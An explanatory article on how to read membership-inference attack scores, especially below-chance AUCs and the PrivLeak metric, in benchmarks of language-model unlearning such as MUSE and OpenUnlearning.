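# How to read below-chance scores in tests of language-model unlearning

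## What unlearning is and how its tests are scored

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model behave as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Those examples might be one person's medical record, a copyrighted novel or a set of papers on dangerous viruses. Large language models memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and remove one training example from a model's billions of numerical parameters, the way one can delete a row from a database.

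### Why developers remove data

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, though lawyers still disagree about how far that right applies to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, states in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that if a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority may order it to erase the offending part of the data set or, if that is impossible, the whole data set or the model itself. The French authority, CNIL, gives more practical guidance in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It states that people can exercise their rights against the model as well as the data set, unless the model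 counts as anonymous, which large language models trained on public sources generally do not.

Another motive is copyright. An author or newspaper may want a model to stop reproducing their text and to show no sign of having trained on it. A third is safety, where the target is usually a body of knowledge rather than a list of records. For example, developers use the WMDP benchmark's multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks to check whether a model has lost knowledge that could help an attacker.

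The obvious remedy in all these cases is to delete the data and train again from scratch. For a large model, this means repeating a very expensive training run, perhaps for each person's request. The GDPR gives a developer one month to respond, extendable by two months. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) suggested collecting requests and retraining periodically, but in its 2026 guidance CNIL accepts that the cost of retraining may be disproportionate.

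A developer who plans ahead can use a faster exact method. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) split the training data into separate shards, trained one model on each and combined the models' votes. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model for the affected shard. On a simple data set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and lowered accuracy much more. The method doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Most work on language models therefore focuses on approximate methods, which adjust the finished model.

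### Three data sets, three models

In a test of an approximate unlearning method, the *forget set* is the training examples to be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training examples. The *holdout set* is comparable examples that the model never trained on. The *original model* was trained on both the forget and retain sets, and applying the unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* was trained in the same way as the original but only on the retain set, so it shows how a model behaves when it has not trained on the forget set.

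Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built all of these for news text in *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark. They collected BBC articles published after August 2023 and divided them at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. They started from LLaMA-2 7B, a language model released before any of the articles appeared. They trained one copy further on the forget and retain articles to produce the original model, and another in the same way on the retain articles alone to produce the retrained model. Retraining was practical because they had to repeat only this short final stage.

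| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | trained on | trained on | never seen |
| Unlearned | trained on, then targeted for removal | trained on | never seen |
| Retrained | never seen | trained on | never seen |

In the bottom row, the forget set and the holdout set have the same status because the retrained model was trained on neither.

Unlearning usually aims to produce a model that nobody can tell from one retrained without the unlearned data. Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data end in different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define the aim exactly, using the distribution of models that a procedure would produce over many runs. A method unlearns an example if training on it and then unlearning it yields the same distribution as never training on it. Lee and colleagues use a working version, in which the unlearned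 model should score about the same as the retrained model on any measurement and any body of text.

Under this aim, an unlearned model fails if its score is either higher or lower than the retrained model's. Much of the field uses a looser goal. Qiu and colleagues observe that outsiders can seldom retrain a large language model, and they restate the goal without reference to a retrained model. The unlearned model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else. In a test built on that goal, less memory of the forget set is always better. Bogen and colleagues draw a related distinction between removing the influence of data and suppressing certain outputs, and they class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression.

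A low score on the unlearned material is enough for some purposes, but not for privacy. A developer who wants a model to be useless to a bomb-maker has little reason to mind if it scores below chance on questions about bombs. Lee and colleagues give the case of a patient whose record is used to train a diagnostic model and is later unlearned. If an observer can work out that the record was in the training data, the observer learns something about the patient's illness, however little of the record the model can still recite.

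### Pushing up the loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its *loss* on a text is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Predictable text has a low loss. Ordinary training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, instead takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is meant to roughly reverse the earlier training. But −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, and the steps do not get smaller once the model has stopped predicting an example. In a simplified classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away from their starting point in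 proportion to the number of steps. They also ran ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. With 1% of the authors to forget, the unlearned model came closest to the retrained one at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. The objective does not indicate when to stop, because it contains the loss on the forget set but no term for the loss that the model would have on text it had never seen.

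*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), the replacement that Zhang and colleagues proposed, adds a brake. Write *p* for the probability that the current model gives to a forget text and *q* for the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO multiplies each ascent step by a weight

W = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *q*^β),

where β is a positive constant. At the start *p* equals *q* and the weight is 1. As *p* falls far below *q* the weight fades towards zero, and in the same simplified setting the drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This makes NPO much more stable, but the brake measures distance from the original model and not from a retrained one. Take β = 0.1, the value in MUSE, and a text of 200 tokens. The weight drops to about 0.02 when the text has become 10²⁰ times less probable, which sounds enormous and amounts to a rise in loss of 0.23 per token. Whether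 that is too little or too much depends on how far apart trained and unseen texts lie for this particular model, and the formula has no access to that gap. Developers often add a term to either method that keeps performance up on the retain set. It protects the rest of the model, but gives the forget set no stopping point.

### Guessing what a model trained on

To measure how a model behaves on the forget set after unlearning, testers use a *membership inference attack*, a procedure from privacy research that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The simplest version guesses "member" if the model's loss on the example is below some threshold.

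Loss is an imprecise sign that a model was trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a more precise score, Min-K% Prob. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase, and that training on the text makes those words much more probable. The score is the average log-probability of the k% of tokens that the model rated least likely. A higher average, closer to zero, suggests that the model was trained on the text.

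Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. Eight are easy, with log-probabilities that add up to −2.0, and two are hard, with log-probabilities of −4.0 and −6.0. The loss is 12.0 / 10 = 1.2. With k = 20, the setting that worked best for Shi and colleagues, the Min-K% Prob score is the average log-probability of the two hard tokens, −5.0. If the model had trained on the sentence, those two log-probabilities might be −1.5 and −2.5. The loss would then fall by 0.6, to 0.6, and the Min-K% Prob score would rise by 3.0, to −2.0. A larger change is not in itself an advantage, because the scores of unrelated texts may be more spread out as well. A score is better if it separates members from non-members more accurately. On Wikipedia articles written before and after several models' training, Shi and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% Prob and 0.67 for plain loss. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes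 a newer detection score, still lists Min-K% Prob among the state-of-the-art methods.

### AUC as a count of pairs

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the attack's correct detections against its false alarms as the threshold varies. If every forget example is paired with every holdout example, the *attack AUC* is also the share of pairs in which the forget example looks more like training data, with ties counting half. Calculating it this way doesn't require a threshold.

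For example, an original model might have losses of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3 on three forget texts and 2.1, 2.5 and 2.8 on three holdout texts. A pair of one forget text and one holdout text is in the expected order when the forget text has the lower loss.

| | Holdout 2.1 | Holdout 2.5 | Holdout 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forget 1.2** | expected | expected | expected |
| **Forget 1.6** | expected | expected | expected |
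| **Forget 2.3** | reversed | expected | expected |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the expected order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An attack that guessed blindly would get half the pairs right on average, so 0.5 is the *chance level*. The attack should also score near 0.5 on the retrained model if the forget and holdout texts are alike.

Some authors, including Lee and colleagues, count the pairs the other way round, so a model that plainly remembers the forget set gets an AUC near 0. Subtracting their figures from 1 puts them on the scale used here, where higher always means more like training data. On that scale, their original news model scores almost exactly 1, far above the 0.72 for Wikipedia articles. The gap is unsurprising because the news model had just been trained on its articles several times, whereas large-scale pretraining usually uses each text once.

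### Three kinds of score

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for unlearning tests, gathers 16 evaluations from three benchmarks. Apart from checks of general usefulness, most results a reader will see belong to one of three families.

*Attack scores* come from membership inference and include the AUC, which describes a whole forget set, and likelihood ratios, which measure the strength of the evidence about a single record. *Extraction rates* measure how much of the forget set a model reproduces when prompted with part of it. For example, a tester might give the model the opening of a news article and compare its continuation with the real one. *Quiz accuracy* is the share of questions about the removed material that the model answers correctly. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and almost zero on continuing a long passage verbatim.

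On all three, the original model normally scores high and unlearning lowers the score, so people usually read a lower score as better. Suppose that gradient ascent on the small example above raises the three forget losses to 6.0, 7.5 and 9.0 and leaves the holdout losses unchanged. All nine pairs are then reversed, and the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0, which would be the best possible result if lower were always better. But we would expect the retrained model, which never saw any of the six texts, to score about 0.5, which is chance, so a score below that needs a different interpretation.

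## Reading an attack score on either side of chance

An attacker can use an AUC of 0.05 just as well as one of 0.95. Suppose a tester compares four forget texts with five holdout texts. The holdout texts have losses of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 under both the original and the unlearned model.

| Model | Losses on the four forget texts | Pairs in the expected order | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
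| Original | 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Unlearned | 2.7, 3.4, 4.0, 5.2 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

Against the original model, the attacker can guess "trained on" whenever the loss is below 1.9, which flags three of the four forget texts and none of the holdout texts. The same rule flags nothing against the unlearned model, but this doesn't show that the unlearning succeeded, because the attacker can reverse the rule and guess "removed" whenever the loss is above 3.0. This again flags three of the four forget texts and none of the holdout texts. Reversing the rule swaps the order of every pair, so it turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*, and 0.05 into 0.95.

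The attacker doesn't need to know which way the developer erred, because a two-sided rule that flags any loss below 1.9 or above 3.0 works equally well on both models. To set those limits, the attacker needs only comparable texts that the model cannot have trained on, such as articles published after its release.

A reversed attack can also reveal more than an ordinary one. An unusually low loss suggests that a record was in the training data, while an unusually high loss suggests that it was there and that someone later had it removed. Revealing both is arguably worse for a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model.

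Lee and colleagues call the two errors *under-unlearning*, when the method has not raised the loss on the forget set enough, and *over-unlearning*, when it has raised the loss abnormally far.

### The Streisand effect

The worry about over-unlearning comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, called it the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. They trained small networks to recognise the faces of ten celebrities and then tried to remove 100 images of one person. The original model named the person correctly in all 100. A model retrained without those images got only 15.3% of them wrong, because it had seen other pictures of the same face. One crude method, which deleted that person from the list of possible answers, produced an error of 100%.

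When Golatkar and colleagues removed every image of the person, the retrained model's error was also 100%, because its training data included no images of them. That error rate was therefore correct for this removal, even though it revealed the unlearning in the other one.

Golatkar and colleagues saw the effect most clearly with a method that continues training with random labels on the forget images. They plotted the entropy of each model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The original model was very confident about the forget images, and the retrained model was less confident. After training on random labels, the entropy for the forget images clustered around the level of blind guessing, which didn't happen with the retrained model. They concluded that a model trained this way may reveal more about the removed images than the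 original model did.

Golatkar and colleagues' theory explains why the direction of a difference between unlearned and retrained models doesn't matter. An attacker can compute various quantities from a model, such as its loss on a particular text. Golatkar and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much any such quantity can reveal about the forget set. The limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the quantity's distribution over unlearned models and its distribution over models retrained without that data. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and otherwise positive, whichever lies higher. The guarantee is therefore strongest when unlearned models match retrained ones, and it weakens again if unlearning pushes the loss past that point.

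*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the Streisand effect as a reason to approximate the retrained model. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that the right target depends on the purpose. A developer removing a harmful bias wants the highest possible error on the forget set, but one protecting a user's privacy wants an error only as high as retraining would give.

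Kurmanji and colleagues also proposed a way to find that point without retraining. Their method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the original image classifier to imitate the original on the retain set and depart from it on the forget set, saving a checkpoint after every pass over the data. The developer then measures the final model's error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set, and "rewinds" to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set was closest to that figure.

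In the example above, the average loss on the holdout texts is 2.4. The average on the forget texts is about 1.6 for the original model and 3.8 for the unlearned one, so rewinding would select a checkpoint between the two. Rewinding therefore supplies the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. However, it matches only the average loss, and individual records may still have unusually high or low losses.

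### Check the direction first

An AUC below 0.5 indicates over-unlearning only if higher means more like training data, so the first step in reading a published AUC is to check the scale's direction against the original model's score. That model trained on the forget set, so the end of the scale nearest its score means "remembered". A score of 0.95 matches the direction assumed here, while a score of 0.05 means the scale is reversed, and subtracting every AUC from 1 corrects it.

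The retrained model usually scores near the middle of either scale, so its score can't show whether the attack works. If the original model also scores near 0.5, the attack cannot detect the training data even before unlearning, so a score near 0.5 afterward is not evidence of removal.

MUSE reverses the usual scale. Lee and colleagues use a version of Min-K% Prob that, like a loss, rises as a text becomes less familiar, so over-unlearned models have AUCs near 1. A reader expecting the usual direction would think these models had forgotten nothing.

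### MUSE's results on news articles

MUSE tests six properties of an unlearned model. Three concern the person who asks for the removal: the model should not repeat the forget set verbatim, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to stay useful and to handle large forget sets and repeated removal requests. In the news test, the forget set contained 0.8 million tokens and the retain set 1.6 million.

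Lee and colleagues compared eight methods. They ran gradient ascent and NPO in three versions each: alone, with continued training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The other two methods first train the original model further on the forget set to strengthen its memorization. *Task vectors* then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model's parameters, while *Who's Harry Potter* subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in next-token probabilities from the original model's probabilities.

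Lee and colleagues ran the gradient methods for up to ten passes over the data, stopping early if the model scored below the retrained model on questions about the retain set. That rule protects the model's usefulness, but it doesn't depend on how familiar the forget set looks, so a method could stop too early or too late for privacy.

To measure privacy, Lee and colleagues compare the AUC of the unlearned model with that of the retrained model:

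PrivLeak = (AUC unlearned − AUC retrained) / AUC retrained.

They report the result as a percentage and accept values between −5 and +5. On their reversed scale, a negative PrivLeak means under-unlearning and a positive one means over-unlearning. The retrained model's AUC is the *reference score*, the score a model gets on the same test when it has not trained on the data. For the news articles it was 0.47, or 0.53 on the scale used here.

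A reader can convert any PrivLeak back into an AUC using the reference score, 0.47. Gradient ascent with retain-set training had a PrivLeak of +108.1, so its AUC on MUSE's scale was 0.47 × (1 + 1.081), or about 0.98. On the scale used here, that is 0.02. The table lists several results converted this way, and its last column gives PrivLeak recalculated from the converted AUCs. The last digits are approximate because 0.47 is rounded.

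| Model | Published PrivLeak | AUC, MUSE's scale | AUC, higher = more like training data | PrivLeak on that scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +88.5 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | −96.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | +85.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | −4.6 |
| NPO | +24.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −21.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | +108.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −95.9 |
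| Who's Harry Potter | +109.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −97.2 |

Gradient ascent with retain-set training almost perfectly reversed the original model's score. Before unlearning, the forget article scored as more familiar than the holdout article in nearly every pair. Afterwards, it scored as less familiar in about 98% of them. An attacker who reversed the rule would therefore do about as well as before. The version with the penalty barely changed the AUC.

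When the benchmark appeared at the ICLR conference in April 2025, Lee and colleagues still reported that only one method avoided severe privacy leakage. On the news articles, only plain gradient ascent fits. But the model it produced scored zero on questions about the retain set, so the model had collapsed, and its good AUC isn't evidence of selective forgetting.

Converting the scores in the July 2024 preprint back into AUCs shows that two of its statements conflict with its own numbers. Lee and colleagues label the +109.6 for Who's Harry Potter "under-unlearn", although by their definition a large positive value means over-unlearning, and they label the same method's +56.5 on the Harry Potter books "over-unlearn". The method's mechanism also suggests over-unlearning, because it lowers the probability of the words that extra training on the forget set made more likely. They also write that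 plain gradient ascent had an AUC above 0.7, but its PrivLeak of +5.2 implies an AUC of 0.49.

### PrivLeak has uneven limits

The last column of the table shows that reversing the scale changes the size of PrivLeak as well as its sign. The difference between the two AUCs stays the same size, but the formula divides it by 0.47 on one scale and by 0.53 on the other.

The limits are uneven too. If the reference score is *r*, the lowest possible PrivLeak is −100, which corresponds to an AUC of 0, and the highest is 100 × (1 − *r*) / *r*. For the news articles, the highest is about +113 on MUSE's scale and about +89 on the opposite scale. The two limits are equally far from zero only when *r* is 0.5. The upper limit is +233 when *r* is 0.3 and +43 when *r* is 0.7.

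Dividing by the reference score matters most when someone compares results from different tests. A PrivLeak of +40 means an AUC of 0.70 if the reference score is 0.5, but 0.98 if it is 0.7. Within a single test the problem is smaller, because every model's difference is divided by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

The choice of scale can change the verdict even within a single test. A model unlearned with plain gradient ascent has a published PrivLeak of +5.2, just outside the accepted range, and Lee and colleagues label it "over-unlearn". On the opposite scale, the same model has a PrivLeak of −4.6, which is within the accepted range.

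In any case, a margin this narrow is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Five percent of 0.47 is an AUC difference of about 0.024. If a tester compares *m* forget texts with *n* holdout texts and the model finds both sets equally familiar, the AUC still varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

With 100 texts in each set, the sampling variation in the score is 0.04, which is larger than the accepted difference. With 1,000 in each, it is 0.013. Scoring the unlearned and retrained models on the same texts cancels some of this variation, but a tester who wants to enforce a five-percent limit should first check that the sample is large enough.

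### Two simpler measures

One alternative is the distance from chance, |AUC − 0.5|, where lower is better. It gives the same value in both directions and doesn't require a retrained model. Another is closeness to the retrained model, 1 − |AUC − AUC retrained|, where higher is better. This too is unaffected by the direction of the scale, as long as both AUCs use the same one. Applied to the news results, they give:

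| Model | Published PrivLeak | Distance from 0.5 | Closeness to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| NPO | +24.4 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | +108.1 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Judging attack scores by their distance from 0.5 ranks plain gradient ascent above the retrained model. That ranking can't be right if the retrained model defines success, and it occurs because the retrained model's own score is not exactly 0.5. The error is small here but would be serious in a test where the forget and holdout sets differ in topic or date.

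Closeness to the retrained model avoids that error but is easy to misread. With a reference score of 0.47, even an AUC of 1, the farthest possible from the reference, gives a closeness of 0.47. A closeness of 0.49 is therefore almost the worst a model can get, although it looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1. A developer who averages this measure with others that do run from 0 to 1 will understate a severe leak.

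The two measures also give different answers on whether gradient ascent with retain-set training made things worse. Compared with the original model's AUC, its AUC is slightly closer to 0.5 but further from the retrained model's. Distance from 0.5 reflects how well an observer who has only the unlearned model could separate forget texts from holdout texts. Distance from the retrained model's AUC reflects how far the unlearned model is from behaving as if it had never been trained on the forget texts. Both measures matter for a privacy claim, and the unlearned model does very badly on both.

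Neither simple measure shows whether a model under-unlearned or over-unlearned, but the sign of PrivLeak does. The most useful report gives the AUCs of the original, unlearned and retrained models and states the direction of the scale, so that readers can calculate any of these measures themselves.

### How privacy changes the ranking of methods

Which method ranks first can depend on whether the benchmark penalises over-unlearning. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, using a language model with about one billion parameters. For a holdout set, they generated more authors with the same prompts. They gave each method three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

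The forgetting score combines four measures of how little the model still knows about the forget set. The privacy score reflects how closely the model matches the retrained model on four membership inference attacks, including plain loss and Min-K% Prob. The utility score covers general performance and whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the removed authors. Dorna and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

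The table gives results for four of the methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards a random direction. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the combination that almost reversed the AUC in MUSE.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
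|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GradDiff has by far the highest forgetting score, 0.97, and ranks first when privacy is left out. When privacy is included, GradDiff ranks last and SimNPO rises from sixth to first. SimNPO's forgetting score is only 0.32, but that is close to the retrained model's 0.31. Even a model that has never seen these authors gets some credit for knowing them, because it can guess part of an answer or how such answers are usually phrased.

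The retrained model is a useful check on the ranking itself. It should come first, since it is what unlearning is trying to imitate. With privacy included, it does. Without privacy, its forgetting and utility scores give a harmonic mean of about 0.47, which would put it below six of the eight methods. (In the version of the ranking without privacy, Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the retrained model, the same figure as in the version with privacy.)

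The result also depends on combining the three scores with a harmonic mean. A plain average would put GradDiff second at 0.59, behind SimNPO at 0.65, even though GradDiff's privacy score is close to zero.

GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 is well below the original model's 0.10 before unlearning. NPO and two methods that train the model to give a different answer, either "I don't know" or an invented alternative, each scored 0.06. By this measure, half of the eight methods left the model less like the retrained model than it had been before. The privacy score alone doesn't show whether a model forgot too much or too little, but the forgetting score helps. The GradDiff model forgot far more than the retrained model, which points to over-unlearning. IdkNLL, another method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", had a privacy score of 0.17 but a forgetting score of only 0.08, which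 points to under-unlearning.

These scores depend on how Dorna and colleagues tuned the methods as well as on the methods themselves. They gave each method 27 tuning trials and chose the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because developers seldom have the retrained model or perfectly matched holdout set needed to measure it. They therefore chose the setting behind GradDiff's 0.003 partly because it forgot so much, and a gentler setting might have leaked less. But a developer who tunes without a reference score can't account for privacy either, and will tend to pick the over-unlearned model.

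## Choosing the reference score

A tester can compare an unlearned model's AUC with chance (0.5) or with a retrained model's AUC. The two comparisons agree only if the forget and holdout texts come from the same distribution.

If a tester splits a collection of similar texts at random into two sets and scores them with a model that trained on neither, the expected AUC is exactly 0.5, because each text was equally likely to land in either set. This holds for any attack and any such model, but only if the split is random. In a real removal request it never is, because people ask for particular records to be removed and the tester has to find comparable ones afterwards.

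### Differences that look like training

Suppose a hospital must remove three discharge letters from 2019 and uses three letters from 2025 as its holdout set. A model retrained without any of the six, but with many other letters from 2019, might have losses of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 on the forget letters and 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 on the holdout letters, because the newer letters mention drugs that were not in its training data. The forget letter has the lower loss in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 even though the model never trained on the forget letters. If the hospital kept unlearning until the AUC reached 0.5, the forget letters would have higher losses than unseen letters from 2019 should, and an observer with other letters from that year could notice.

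A difference in style can push the reference score below chance. Forget texts full of rare names and misspellings are hard to predict, so a retrained model might score 0.35 on them. An unlearned model with the same score would be behaving as intended.

Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*. When members and non-members come from different distributions, a membership inference attack partly detects that difference, so an auditor can greatly overestimate how much the model leaks. For example, sorting the hospital's letters by date separates the two sets perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but it doesn't use the model and reveals nothing about what any model trained on. The Wikipedia test of Min-K% Prob has the same weakness. Its members are older than its non-members, so some of the average AUC of 0.72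 may reflect the dates.

An attack that never queries the model is therefore a useful check on the data. Before scoring anything, a tester can train a simple word-count classifier to tell half of the forget texts from half of the holdout texts, and test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, the sets differ and 0.5 is not a safe reference. But the classifier's own AUC can't serve as the reference, because a feature such as a date stamp may separate the sets perfectly and barely affect a language model's loss. A classifier that does no better than chance also doesn't prove that the sets match, because differences that word counts don't capture may still affect a large language model.

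The retain set can also change the reference score. *DUSK* ("Do Not Unlearn Shared Knowledge", 2025) compares the forget set with a holdout set of unseen data. If the retain set covers some of the same facts as the forget set, the forget texts will resemble a retrained model's training data more than the holdout texts do, and the model's AUC will be above 0.5 even though it never trained on the forget set. *DUSK* allows for this by measuring the unlearned model's AUC relative to the retrained model's.

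A reference score is also valid for only one attack. By default, the MUSE code that Lee and colleagues released averages over the least likely 40% of tokens, but a tester can switch to other percentages or to perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. The same difference between two sets may change these attacks' scores by different amounts, so anyone who changes the attack has to score the retrained model again.

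Distribution shift can't explain every bad score. *GUARD* (2025), which proposes a way to block unlearned content during text generation, reports a PrivLeak of 109.6 on MUSE's news articles and repeats a warning to treat such scores with caution because news depends on time. But Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, and their retrained model's AUC of 0.47 on MUSE's reversed scale already includes any difference between the sets. A PrivLeak of 109.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99, and timing doesn't explain the gap between that and the retrained model's 0.47.

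### A score below 0.5 before any removal

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a low score unrelated to over-unlearning. The paper tests whether attackers can recover personal details after unlearning, mainly using the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages from the energy company's staff that a US regulator made public. When explaining why its benchmark excludes Min-K% Prob, the paper reports that the method's AUC on the forget set was 0.436 for the original model and 0.424 for an unlearned one.

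The original model's AUC was already below 0.5 before unlearning, and unlearning moved it by only 0.012. A reader who saw only the second number might miss this and suspect over-unlearning. The usual check on the direction of the scale doesn't help here, because the original model's score is too close to 0.5. If the scale were reversed, the two scores would be 0.564 and 0.576, which are just as hard to interpret.

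Chen and colleagues conclude that Min-K% Prob cannot detect whether unlearning has occurred. They also point out that it measures whether a text was in the training data, whereas they want to know whether the model will reveal a phone number. The second point is a good reason to leave it out of their benchmark, but two AUCs are not enough to support the first. The AUCs show that this attack detected little change on these texts, but not why. The comparison texts may have been easier to predict than the forget set. The attack may be weak on short items, such as a question about one person's email address. Or the base model may already have been trained on the public emails, including some that served as non-members.

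The retrained model's AUC would help separate these explanations. If it were 0.43, the attack would have found no sign that the original model was trained on the forget set. If it were 0.30, the original model's 0.436 would be evidence that it remembered the forget set, and the unlearned model's 0.424 would mean that most of that memory remained. An AUC below 0.5 is therefore consistent with over-unlearning, under-unlearning or no detectable training.

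### One collapse, two labels

MUSE's other data set shows how a reference score away from 0.5 might affect a published verdict. The forget set is the Harry Potter books, and the retain set is articles from a fan wiki about them. Lee and colleagues started from a model that had not seen the books in pretraining. They note that a retrained model's AUC is generally about 0.5, but built-in differences between the forget and holdout sets can shift it.

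The PrivLeak scores put an upper limit on the reference AUC for the books. Who's Harry Potter scored +56.5, so its AUC was 1.565 times the retrained model's. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the retrained model's AUC is at most 0.64 on MUSE's scale, if the published +56.5 is correct. This limit makes it possible to compare plain gradient ascent on the two data sets.

| Plain gradient ascent | News | Books |
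|---|---|---|
| Reciting the forget set | 0 | 0 |
| Answering questions about the forget set | 0 | 0 |
| Answering questions about the retain set | 0 | 0 |
| PrivLeak | +5.2 | −25.0 |
| Published label | over-unlearn | under-unlearn |
| Retrained model's AUC, MUSE's scale | 0.47 | at most 0.64 |
| Unlearned model's AUC, MUSE's scale | 0.49 | at most 0.48 |

In both cases one pass of gradient ascent destroyed the model. "Under-unlearn" is an odd label for a model that can neither recite nor answer anything. More likely, the wrecked model gives nearly arbitrary probabilities to all texts, which leaves its AUC near 0.5, and the label depends on the reference score. If the reference for the books is close to its upper limit of 0.64, the model's AUC is about 0.48 and the label is an artefact. If the reference is 0.5, the model's AUC is 0.375, and the books really do score as somewhat more familiar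 than the holdout texts.

The original models' scores favour the explanation that the result is an artefact. The original books model scored 99.8 out of 100 for reciting the books, while the original news model scored 58.4 for reciting the news. We would expect the attack to separate text memorised this well from the holdout set almost perfectly, as it did for the news, where the original model's PrivLeak was −99.8. For the books it was only −57.5. Holdout texts that were easy to predict for some other reason would explain this weaker separation, and would also push the retrained model's AUC above 0.5 on MUSE's scale. This evidence is indirect, and the retrained model's AUC would settle the question.

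Later results on the same books suggest that wrecked models don't all have similar PrivLeak scores. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) used synthetic texts instead of the original books for unlearning. With textbook-style texts, gradient ascent had a PrivLeak of +25.42, labelled "over-unlearn", and another method, OBLIVIATE, had −6.89, labelled "under-unlearn". Both resulting models scored more than 90% below the retrained model on questions about the retain set and could answer almost none of the questions about the books. A tester should therefore check that a model still works before treating its AUC as evidence about what it remembers.

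### How much the scores vary by chance

Even a correct reference score is an estimate with sampling error. Under the sampling formula given with PrivLeak, the AUC's standard error for two equally familiar sets is about 0.04 with 100 texts in each set and 0.02 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many texts. The AUC of 0.436 in *PrivUn* is 0.064 below chance. That gap is 1.6 standard errors with 100 texts in each set, which sampling error could plausibly explain, but more than three with 400, in which case the tester should look for a real difference between the sets.

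The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Four hundred passages from seven novels by one author share characters, vocabulary and style, so they provide less information than 400 separate documents, and the true error is larger than the formula gives. The formula also applies only when the expected AUC is 0.5. For any other reference score, a tester can estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole documents and recalculating the AUC.

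Using more texts does not reduce the error that comes from randomness in training. The random seed determines things like the order of the training examples, so two models retrained with different seeds will have somewhat different AUCs on the same texts. A single retrained model therefore gives only one possible reference score.

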